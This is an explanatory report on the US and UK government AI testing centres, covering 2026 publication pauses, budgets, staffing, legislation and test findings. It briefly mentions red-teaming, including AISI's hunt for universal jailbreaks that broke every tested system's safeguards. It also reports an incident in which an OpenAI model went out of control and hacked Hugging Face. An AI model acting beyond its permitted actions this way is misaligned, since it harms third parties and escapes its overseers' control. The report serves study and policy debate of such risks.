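On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order on frontier models, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's summary. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

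That concern soon led the Commerce Department to a much bigger intervention. Five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) set out the dates in a letter of 3 August. On 12 June the department used an export-control power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as only a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department restored Mythos 5 to some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

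CAISI should have been central to this episode, because its parent department made the decision, which concerned how dangerous a model was and how well its safeguards held. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Yet Transformer concludes that their evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed the department to help reopen access, while others argued for terms friendlier to industry. CAISI also played only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

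Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources and on other outlets' reporting, and CAISI's private advice may have influenced officials more than those sources and outlets knew. But no public CAISI finding explains why officials imposed the controls or lifted them.

The senators complained that the process was opaque and unpredictable and might push customers towards Chinese models, but they didn't object to government intervention as such. One of their nine requests was for an account of who evaluates risk and who decides on access, including CAISI's role. They also wanted Congress to put the review of frontier models into law.

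### What CAISI published after June

Some accounts, including the Associated Press story in November, say that CAISI stopped publishing. That is only partly true. Three publications came out after the June instruction:

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese open-weight model |
| July | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK's AISI | Hacking ability of a Chinese model |
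| November | Draft guidance on uplift studies | Test methods, with no results for a particular model |

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the date of the first. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cites the second in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026). The joint assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

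The pause therefore had exceptions, or had loosened by mid-July. Both models were Chinese, which suggests that officials were mainly worried about disclosing what American models can do. That explanation is incomplete, because the GLM-5.2 report also includes hacking scores for the American models Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

CAISI doesn't appear to have published an assessment of any model since July. In late November, the newest item on its NIST page was still its assessment of GLM-5.2. The page isn't a full record, since it omits Kimi K3, but the gap is striking because developers released several much stronger models in that period.

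Khanna's main complaint was that CAISI's published reports no longer included findings on censorship and party talking points in Chinese models, which CAISI is supposed to check for under the AI Action Plan. The GLM-5.2 report supports his claim, as it covers ability, security and safeguards but not political content. CAISI may have run those tests without publishing the results, or it may not have run them.

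Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, may have been the first senator to object publicly. On 26 June he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's earlier work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

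CAISI has good reason to hold some results back. A report that explains how a model broke into a system could help an attacker, and publishing early could expose a flaw before the developer fixes it. But CAISI could withhold those details and still publish scores, as it did for GLM-5.2. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether a decision like the one on Fable and Mythos followed the evidence.

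### Who directs CAISI now

Fall resigned in July after three months. No reason was public at the time, according to *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The administration doesn't appear to have named a permanent director as of early December.

In October the White House sought closer control of CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier. That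 was around the time of Burns's removal, so the White House was involved in running the centre well before October.

The Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. This is probably a version of the October plan. The arrangement seems to have changed who gives CAISI its instructions, though CAISI formally remains part of NIST.

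Trump had meanwhile created an AI "Super Intelligence Force". He announced it on 4 October, the Sunday after he met leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Open Magazine reports that the Force is to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry and public groups. The same month, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar", to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the US ahead in AI.

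By November the White House said that Trump had formally established the Force, but it didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. No public information indicates that CAISI belongs to the Force or that the Force has taken over testing. The most likely arrangement is that CAISI supplies test results and the Force helps settle policy, with Kratsios and Cairncross in between. If so, a CAISI finding could pass through Raman, the two White House officials and Clayton before it affected a decision, and any of them could set it aside.

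### Closeness to the White House

Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House will alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

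Supporters think that closeness could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The June decision gives them a good argument, because other people made it even though CAISI had tested the model and was part of the department that issued the order. Three CAISI officials working near Cairncross might have had a better chance of being heard. Critics also can't claim that CAISI was safe in the Commerce Department, since the White House removed Burns while CAISI was there.

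The argument about money is weaker because the White House can ask for a larger budget, but Congress has to appropriate it. Members who suspect that CAISI has become a political office may be less willing to fund it.

No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI result. But officials have removed a director and restricted publication, and Cairncross, who helped to impose the pause, is one of the two people to whom CAISI's senior staff were due to report. That makes the critics' worry more than hypothetical. A fairly easy remedy would be to require CAISI to publish at least its scores by a fixed date, with a written reason for anything it withheld. Its staff could then work closely with the White House, and outsiders could still see when a decision went against the evidence.

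## The US testing centre: its budget and staff

CAISI's supporters hope that working closely with the White House will bring it more money, and it has very little now. For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress gave NIST about $1.85 billion. It set aside at least $55 million of that for NIST's AI research, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to the statement accompanying the spending law, quoted by the budget news service Federal Budget IQ. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI had received the same amount in each of the previous two years, so its appropriation hasn't grown since it opened.

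### $10 million or $15 million

Some published figures for CAISI's 2026 funding are 50% higher than others because they include a loan. The Technology Modernization Fund lent CAISI $10 million, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Transformer adds half of the loan to the $10 million appropriation and gets $15 million, while the Associated Press story carried by ABC News counts only the appropriation. Transformer therefore puts the funding of Britain's AISI at almost six times CAISI's, and the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

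The even split between the two years may be only approximate. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that GSA, which helps run the fund, transferred $4.3 million for "IT modernization" in 2025. That is probably the first instalment, but the document lists no such transfer for 2026.

The loan was also meant for more than testing the most advanced models. Its stated purpose, as quoted by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, includes "the secure and effective adoption of AI across the federal government". IFP still counts the loan as part of CAISI's budget because the money was also for building evaluation tools and testing models and safeguards.

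For fiscal 2027, $10 million is the better figure. The loan covered only the two earlier years, and Congress has so far passed only stopgap funding, which normally keeps spending at the previous year's rate. Unless CAISI had loan money left over, its budget fell by about a third on 1 October 2026. It may also have to repay the fund. If it had to repay the full $10 million over five years, each year's repayment would equal a fifth of its current appropriation.

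### Staff, pay and departures

NIST's budget request counts CAISI's staff together with the rest of NIST's AI staff. NIST had the equivalent of 67 full-time employees on AI in fiscal 2025 and planned for 82 in 2026, so CAISI's own staff must be smaller. NIST committed about $570,000 per full-time AI employee in 2025, including contracts, grants and equipment. At that rate, $10 million would support about 18 people and $15 million about 26. CAISI could have had around 40 in 2026 if it spent nearly all its money on staff, not counting people on loan from other organisations. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

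NIST wants to add specialists to CAISI, including two in "senior cyber offense", and budgets $143,913 or $169,279 for each, depending on seniority. NIST has its own pay bands, but both salaries would be below the top of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, which was $195,200 in Washington in 2025. A US Tech Force fellow spending two years at another agency could earn more than a senior scientist at CAISI.

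AI companies pay far more than either. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that this makes testing experts especially hard to recruit. FedScoop reports that he wants CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", which he said "does require resources".

CAISI has some ways around the pay limits. According to IFP, NIST can pay more than the usual maximum for certain senior scientific posts and for people hired through the "excepted service", which is outside the ordinary competitive process. It can also borrow staff temporarily from universities and other outside bodies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and from partner agencies without charge. A House bill would let CAISI hire a limited number of "critical technical experts". The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed an amendment to remove the limit but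 withdrew it because the right number wasn't yet clear.

Even with these limits, CAISI has recruited some prominent people. Transformer reported in summer 2026 that its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models. But CAISI lost two directors between April and July, and ABC News reports other departures without giving a number. The White House's October plan, described by Reuters, would move three more senior officials out of the Commerce Department. If CAISI has about 30 people, they would be a tenth of its staff and a much larger share of its leadership. The three may well keep working on testing after the move.

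NIST has also had trouble spending the AI money it already gets. In fiscal 2025 it had $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million, and it had 81 AI posts but the equivalent of only 67 full-time employees. The government lost thousands of technology workers that year, so 2025 may not be typical. NIST planned to catch up in 2026 by committing $70 million, $14 million more than that year's appropriation. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, and CAISI may have done better or worse than the rest.

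### What IFP thinks CAISI needs

IFP estimated what it would cost CAISI to carry out everything the Commerce Department and the AI Action Plan have assigned to it. The calculation starts with one specialist at the top of the General Schedule:

$195,200 × 1.8 = $351,360, or about $350,000 a year.

The multiplier of 1.8 covers benefits and other internal running costs. At this cost per person, CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people, leaving nothing for computing, outside contractors or grants. The extra $5 million from the loan would have paid for 14 more people.

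IFP then costed two versions of the centre. The "equipped" one would do all of its assigned work for $84 million a year, and the "limited" one would do the essentials for $26 million.

| Work | Cost in the $84 million version | Limits of the $26 million version |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | No joint research with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and no hackathons |
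| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | Basic evaluations and baseline standards only |
| Track AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million | Core tests of new models, but fewer and less often; little influence on what intelligence agencies collect |
| Share findings, shape foreign standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | Meetings twice a year; no work on adding AI to industry's incident-response standards or on protecting developers' secrets from theft |

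These four items add up to $52 million. The other $32 million would pay for leaders, support staff, overhead, contractors and computing.

The limited version would still test new American and foreign models for the dangers that worry officials most, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and check foreign models for backdoors and propaganda. It would have only a minimal role in a planned centre through which banks, power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure would warn each other about AI-enabled attacks. So much of the difference between $26 million and $84 million would pay for using test results or testing more widely, and less would pay for the core tests.

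### How well the estimate holds up

IFP wants a larger CAISI, and it consulted members of leading AI evaluation organisations, who probably want one too. It also signed a letter that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), sent to House appropriators in April asking for more money for NIST and CAISI. Support also comes from industry. The software company Workday and the Software & Information Industry Association signed the letter, and OpenAI has separately called for more funding.

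The 34 posts NIST wants to add to CAISI have an average salary of about $146,000, a quarter less than IFP assumed. With IFP's multiplier, each person would cost $262,000, so $10 million would pay for 38 people instead of 28. IFP says its single salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical staff. NIST may be unable to fill these posts at the salaries it has budgeted.

IFP based its multiplier of 1.8 on NIST's research account, where the ratio of internal running costs to salaries was 1.78 in 2025. Most of the staff paid from that account work in physical laboratories with expensive equipment. A team that tests software needs less of this equipment, so 1.8 may be too high, particularly because IFP then adds more for overhead and budgets for computing separately.

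The computing allowance looks too low. IFP sets it at 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, and adds another 10% for contractors and grants. If the budget covers only staff, overhead and these two allowances, the limited version would have about $1.8 million a year for computing and the equipped version about $5.7 million.

If CAISI gives each model 20 tries at each of 400 test tasks, and each try costs $10, testing one model costs $80,000, and the limited version could afford to test 22 models a year. If each try costs $100 because the model works for hours on a difficult hacking task, testing one model costs $800,000, and the limited version could afford only two. IFP points out that testers have to experiment with different set-ups to find out what a model can really do, which means many more runs. CAISI's costs would be much lower if developers let it use their models for free, but it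 would still have to pay to run open-weight models such as GLM-5.2.

Computing could get a larger share of the money in NIST's request than in IFP's model, where it gets 7%. The requested $16 million increase includes $1.8 million for equipment and $1.9 million for communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges. NIST doesn't label either sum as computing, but if most of both were, computing would get about a fifth of the increase. Pay and benefits make up only 32% of the increase.

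IFP also assumes that CAISI can build most of its tests early and then use them for many years without major updates, which would free the engineers for other work. This assumption probably makes the total too low. The mathematics test in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, dated from 2025 and was already too easy. Tests for backdoors or dangerous biology may last longer, but a centre that keeps testing the newest models will have to keep writing new tasks.

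The estimates for salaries and overhead look too high, and those for computing and test-building look too low. These errors partly cancel out, so $26 million is a reasonable guess for a centre that does the core work. The $84 million figure is much less certain because it depends on how many secondary tasks one thinks CAISI should have.

IFP's comparison with Britain is weaker. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing AI if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does, but testing a model costs about the same for a large country as for a small one.

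### Four routes to more money

| Route | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Congress had not settled 2027 spending by late November; stopgap funding expires on 11 December |
| House bill H.R. 9363 | Authorizes $20 million a year until 2032 | Committee approved it in June; no House floor vote by mid-September |
| Great American AI Act | Would authorize $100 million | Stalled as a draft; its sponsors have moved parts of it as separate bills |
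| Transfers within NIST | Up to NIST, within limits set by Congress | Possible without a new law |

The president's request is the most direct route, because an appropriation provides actual money. NIST wants to add $16 million to CAISI's "existing base" of $11 million, presumably the $10 million adjusted for inflation. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing for the July hearing, treats the $11 million base and the $11 million for testing as one sum. The request is close to IFP's limited version, but IFP notes that officials prepared it before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both much better at hacking than earlier models.

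The increase is part of a budget request that would cut NIST's total funding by 54%, to $854 million. About two thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that Congress added in 2026, but NIST would also cut quantum research by about a third and end its support for small manufacturers. Members of Congress who want to protect those programmes have a reason to reject the request even if they support CAISI.

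The House and Senate were still working on separate bills in November. The House committee approved its version in May, 32 to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had a draft dated 12 November. A week later, the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported that negotiators had not agreed on funding levels. Another stopgap would probably keep CAISI funded at its old rate for longer.

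H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI but would not itself provide the money. That amount is twice CAISI's current appropriation but $7 million less than the president requested. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, supported a higher figure.

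According to Transformer, the bill authorizes only $20 million because that was the ceiling the Appropriations Committee had set at the time, and a House procedural rule keeps bills from authorizing more. At the July hearing, Obernolte again said that CAISI would need close to $100 million. He cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had gone out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

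The bill has since made little visible progress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. If the bill doesn't pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Obernolte will have to introduce it again.

The $100 million figure comes from the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Kelley (2026) reported in June, in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. According to Transformer, that provision was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately. One part, a July bill, would require audits and transparency reports from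 developers of the most advanced models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

NIST could also move money to CAISI from its other work. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over 70% of its main research account, which IFP puts at about $1.1 billion. The account was larger in 2026, at $1.25 billion, but $405 million of that was for projects Congress had named. If IFP's 70% applies to the remaining $844 million, about $590 million is flexible. Raising CAISI's budget to $26 million would take less than 3% of that, and raising it to $84 million would take an eighth.

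A transfer that large would be harder in 2027. According to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the House bill would cut the account to $725 million, excluding such projects. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and acting head of CAISI, would have to take the money from laboratories that are already losing funding. Congress's phrase "up to $10,000,000" also suggests that appropriators would expect him to consult them first.

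The smaller options in IFP's list could help for a year or two. The Commerce Department has a fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could pay CAISI to evaluate models for them, which would suit a department that has to test a high-impact tool but lacks the specialists. Congress could also pass the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation to accept private money for NIST's work, including fellowships. The foundation would need strict rules on donors, since AI developers could otherwise help pay the people who test their models.

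### What putting CAISI into law would change

H.R. 9363 would also establish CAISI in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A future commerce secretary would then need Congress's approval to close it or replace its duties. Transformer argues that this stability might help CAISI recruit, which seems plausible, since a specialist who leaves a company for a government job risks that job not existing in two years.

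Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with the bill's money CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more."

Transformer also expects a law to protect CAISI from political influence. A law would protect against attempts to abolish the centre, but preventing the kinds of interference seen so far would take specific rules on who appoints the director and when CAISI must publish. NIST's firm basis in statute didn't stop the White House from removing CAISI's director or officials from pausing its reports.

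The bill calls for a study of whether CAISI should have more powers and whether it should move from NIST to another office in the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department instead. The Commerce Department's job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in American products. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with national security work.

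The draft Great American AI Act would go much further by taking CAISI out of NIST and having it license the independent organisations that audit AI models. Developers of the most advanced models would have to hire a licensed auditor, although they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. CAISI would then have some legal power over the industry for the first time.

### The case against simply enlarging it

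A bigger CAISI might repeat work that others already do. IFP concedes that companies are good at measuring models' general abilities, so it assigns few people to that in either version. It also expects the energy and homeland security departments to share the work of building tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Since the June order, the NSA and its partners have been responsible for classified tests of hacking ability. Part of the $24.6 million for evaluations and standards may therefore duplicate what other agencies will have to pay for.

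Some duplication is worth having, though. A company benefits from flattering results, and only an outsider with its own questions can correct them, as CAISI did with Z.ai's coding claims. Classified tests can't correct them for the public or most civilian agencies, because they won't see the scores. The objection to duplication is stronger inside NIST, where IFP thinks much of CAISI's work now overlaps with the Information Technology Laboratory's AI research. Merging some of that work could give CAISI more staff without a larger NIST budget.

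Hiring speed is a more practical problem. NIST expects its 34 new posts at CAISI to be vacant for an average of a quarter of the first year, so it counts them as 25 full-time employees in 2027. If the limited version hires at that pace, CAISI will grow noticeably within a year. Raising its budget from $10 million to $84 million in one step would mean recruiting well over a hundred specialists at salaries below what the Tech Force can offer, under an acting director who also runs the rest of NIST. Much of the money would probably go to contractors or remain unspent.

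More money also wouldn't make anyone act on CAISI's findings. Its tests apparently had little influence on the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, and doubling the number of testers wouldn't have changed that. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their latest models at the time listed several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI's larger staff may explain some of that, but CAISI could also have given the companies findings that they didn't publish.

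This is a good argument for requiring CAISI to publish more if its budget increases. It is a weak reason to keep the budget at $10 million, because officials can't use tests that CAISI doesn't have the staff to run. Congress could hold NIST to the target it has already proposed: NIST aims to publish eight reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 if it gets the increase, and four if it doesn't.

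## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has several times the funding and staff of CAISI but no greater legal power. It is a research unit inside a government department, has no statute of its own, and can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees.

### From a taskforce to an institute

The British government gave AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, £100 million in 2023 to start a new team, so that sum isn't comparable with the yearly budgets that followed. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By March 2026 it had over 100 and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026).

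The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its funding on its website as £66 million per financial year. That was correct for the year to March 2026, when DSIT allocated it that amount. But DSIT (2025) planned only £60 million for each of the following four years to "maintain current operations", a cut of 9% before inflation. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £54 million bought in 2025/26. The four years add up to the £240 million that AISI received in the June 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT warns that its final spending may differ from its plans.

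The government changed course in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million. The document gives no yearly breakdown, but if the money is spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have £100 million a year.

### Eight times CAISI's budget, or almost six

ABC News arrives at eight times and Transformer at almost six mainly because only Transformer counts CAISI's loan, but the two also seem to have used different British figures. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate:

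| AISI's budget | In dollars | Multiple of $10 million | Multiple of $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| £66 million (2025/26) | $89 million | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| £60 million (2026/27) | $81 million | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| £100 million (possible from 2027/28) | $134 million | 13.4 | 8.9 |

AISI has "eight times" CAISI's funding if the amounts compared are £60 million and $10 million, and "almost six times" if they are £66 million and $15 million. Eight is the better figure now that the loan period is over. If Congress gave CAISI the $27 million that the president requested, the ratio would fall to three, or to five if AISI had £100 million.

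The two budgets pay for somewhat different things. AISI awards research grants and studies how AI influences people, while CAISI helps industry write standards. AISI also has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, which don't appear to come out of its own budget. It shares those machines with the rest of British science, so the £1.5 billion figure overstates AISI's own use. The machines are most useful for open-weight models and AISI's own experiments, because developers run their closed models on their own computers.

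### Pay, recruitment and departures

Salaries are probably a fairly small part of AISI's budget. If 100 technical staff each cost £150,000 a year, including pensions and other employment costs, the total is £15 million, a quarter of the 2026/27 budget. The rest has to cover policy and operations staff, computing, contractors and grants.

AISI can pay more than most of the civil service. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, combining an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance". At the top of the range, the allowance exceeded the salary. The top figure is about $195,000, compared with the $169,279 that NIST budgets for a senior specialist at CAISI. Leading AI companies can still offer several times as much, including shares, so AISI also has to attract people with the work, such as the chance to test models that the public hasn't seen.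 DSIT brings in outside experts through an exchange programme and a newer scheme for recruiting AI specialists, though both serve the whole department rather than AISI alone.

Several of AISI's leaders came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer from 2024, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. People with this background know how developers train and protect models, so they know where to look for faults. They may also have friends, shares or job prospects at the companies they examine.

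People also move from government to AI companies. In *AI safety and ARIA governance*, a September 2026 letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chair Chi Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford's new job. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. He didn't work for AISI at the time, but the same rules on outside interests matter there.

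AISI doesn't appear to publish a turnover rate, but its leadership has changed a good deal. Oliver Ilott was director when he and Leung reviewed its first twelve months in *Our First Year*. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025. Henry de Zoete had the job by September 2026. Leung gave up her full-time post that month for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows that by October Irving was chief scientist at Resolution, an organisation he had co-founded.

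AISI's two most senior technical leaders therefore both stopped working there full-time within about a year. This turnover was less chaotic than CAISI's, which had three directors in four months, and AISI's team of more than 100 can absorb departures more easily than CAISI's team of about 30.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the institute's name in February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The aim was to focus the institute on national security risks and crime, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a notice from the defence and aerospace trade association ADS Group. AISI also gained a team that works with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI.

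AISI's remit is broader in practice than its new name suggests. In a statement to UK Parliament, the government said that AISI would test models from any country, open or closed, and share its research with allies. It also cited a warning that malicious people might not be the only source of danger, which leaves room for work on AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. AISI still studies alignment (whether a system reliably behaves as intended), ways to control a system that doesn't, and AI's influence on people's opinions. In June 2026 it published RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, in text and speech and in five languages.

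AISI's remit doesn't extend to many everyday harms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and AI that flags workers for discipline without good reason. The committee found that many regulators deal with some of these harms but no single body co-ordinates them. A stronger AISI would do little for a worker wrongly flagged for discipline, because it tests what the most advanced models can do, not how an employer uses a particular system.

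### Access by agreement

AISI gets early access to closed models through voluntary agreements, which DSIT says are in place with the major frontier developers. AISI expanded its arrangement with Google DeepMind through a memorandum on joint research. In April 2024, it announced an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them.

Developers can benefit from this arrangement because specialists try to break their safeguards, and they can tell customers that outsiders have tested them. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI worked with both institutes in 2025 and gave AISI deep access to their systems. AISI's testers could see much that an outside attacker would have to guess, so they could search for weaknesses much faster.

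The weakness of voluntary access was obvious early. In May 2024 a committee of MPs expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. DSIT's agreements seemed to have solved that problem until September 2026. That month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give AISI its newest model, the second time in a month for Anthropic.

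The companies may have had no choice but to refuse. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites reports in *The Telegraph* that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models, but had reversed its decision by 11 October. If that block explains the refusals, AISI depends on the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'. A British law could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain, but an American company whose own government ordered it not to submit them might launch in Britain later, or not at all.

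### What AISI has found

AISI's broadest public evidence is its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests in fields such as hacking, chemistry and biology. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Leung called the *Trends Report* "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far" on the speed of AI progress.

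One set of tests used hacking tasks graded by the experience a person would need. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. By 2025, the best models completed about half. That year AISI also tested the first model that could complete tasks that normally require at least ten years' experience. These results are at least a year old, and models have improved considerably since.

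To test safeguards, AISI's staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer harmful requests across a whole subject, not just one question. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that they got past the safeguards of every system they tested, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. This is progress against casual misuse, but much less reassuring about a determined group, since hiring two specialists for seven hours at £100 an hour each would cost £1,400. Protection also varied between companies, and once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can use it without searching for their own.

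AISI has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking by testing both on the same abilities. In 2026 it reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's assessment similarly put GLM-5.2 about four months behind at hacking.

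That gap limits how much safeguards on closed models can achieve. If OpenAI or Anthropic blocks a dangerous kind of request, an attacker may need to wait only a few months for an equally capable open-weight model, and anyone can remove that model's refusals. Defenders have roughly that long to fix the software flaws that such models can find.

AISI published a study of political persuasion in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, almost 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 AI models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. The researchers compared people's views before and after, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The methods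 that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Few companies would test for this, because a developer has little commercial reason to recruit 77,000 people to measure a political risk. AISI's larger budget allows such studies, although they are only loosely related to "security" in the usual sense.

The public learns about AISI's findings on particular unreleased models mostly through the developers' system cards, which report safety tests, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. The AISI findings in these cards are good evidence that the institute finds real problems, since a company has no obvious reason to invent flaws in its own product. But readers can't infer much from them about how many problems remain, because the company decides what to publish.

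### Testing software and research grants

AISI gives away much of its testing software. Its main tool, Inspect, released in spring 2024, handles the parts that most evaluations have in common. The tester supplies a set of tasks and a rule for marking them. Inspect then sends each task to the model, lets the model use tools such as a command line, manages multi-turn conversations, and records the results. A script can mark some tasks, such as the hacking test where the model must find a hidden string. Another AI model can mark open-ended answers, but the tester then has to check how often that model marks wrongly.

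Shared software makes results easier to compare, because two teams can run the same test in the same way. It also saves small institutes from writing their own. DSIT calls Inspect an "international reference point", and in June 2026 AISI released more of the software it uses for evaluations. AISI can publish this software while keeping its test questions secret.

The grants support researchers outside government. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund with awards of up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects. Its subjects include preventing misuse, protecting critical systems and keeping AI under human oversight. AISI says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million for grants, and that wording suggests the total includes partners' contributions. Grants let AISI draw on people who would never join the civil service,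 but it still needs its own staff to test unreleased models, because developers show these to very few outsiders.
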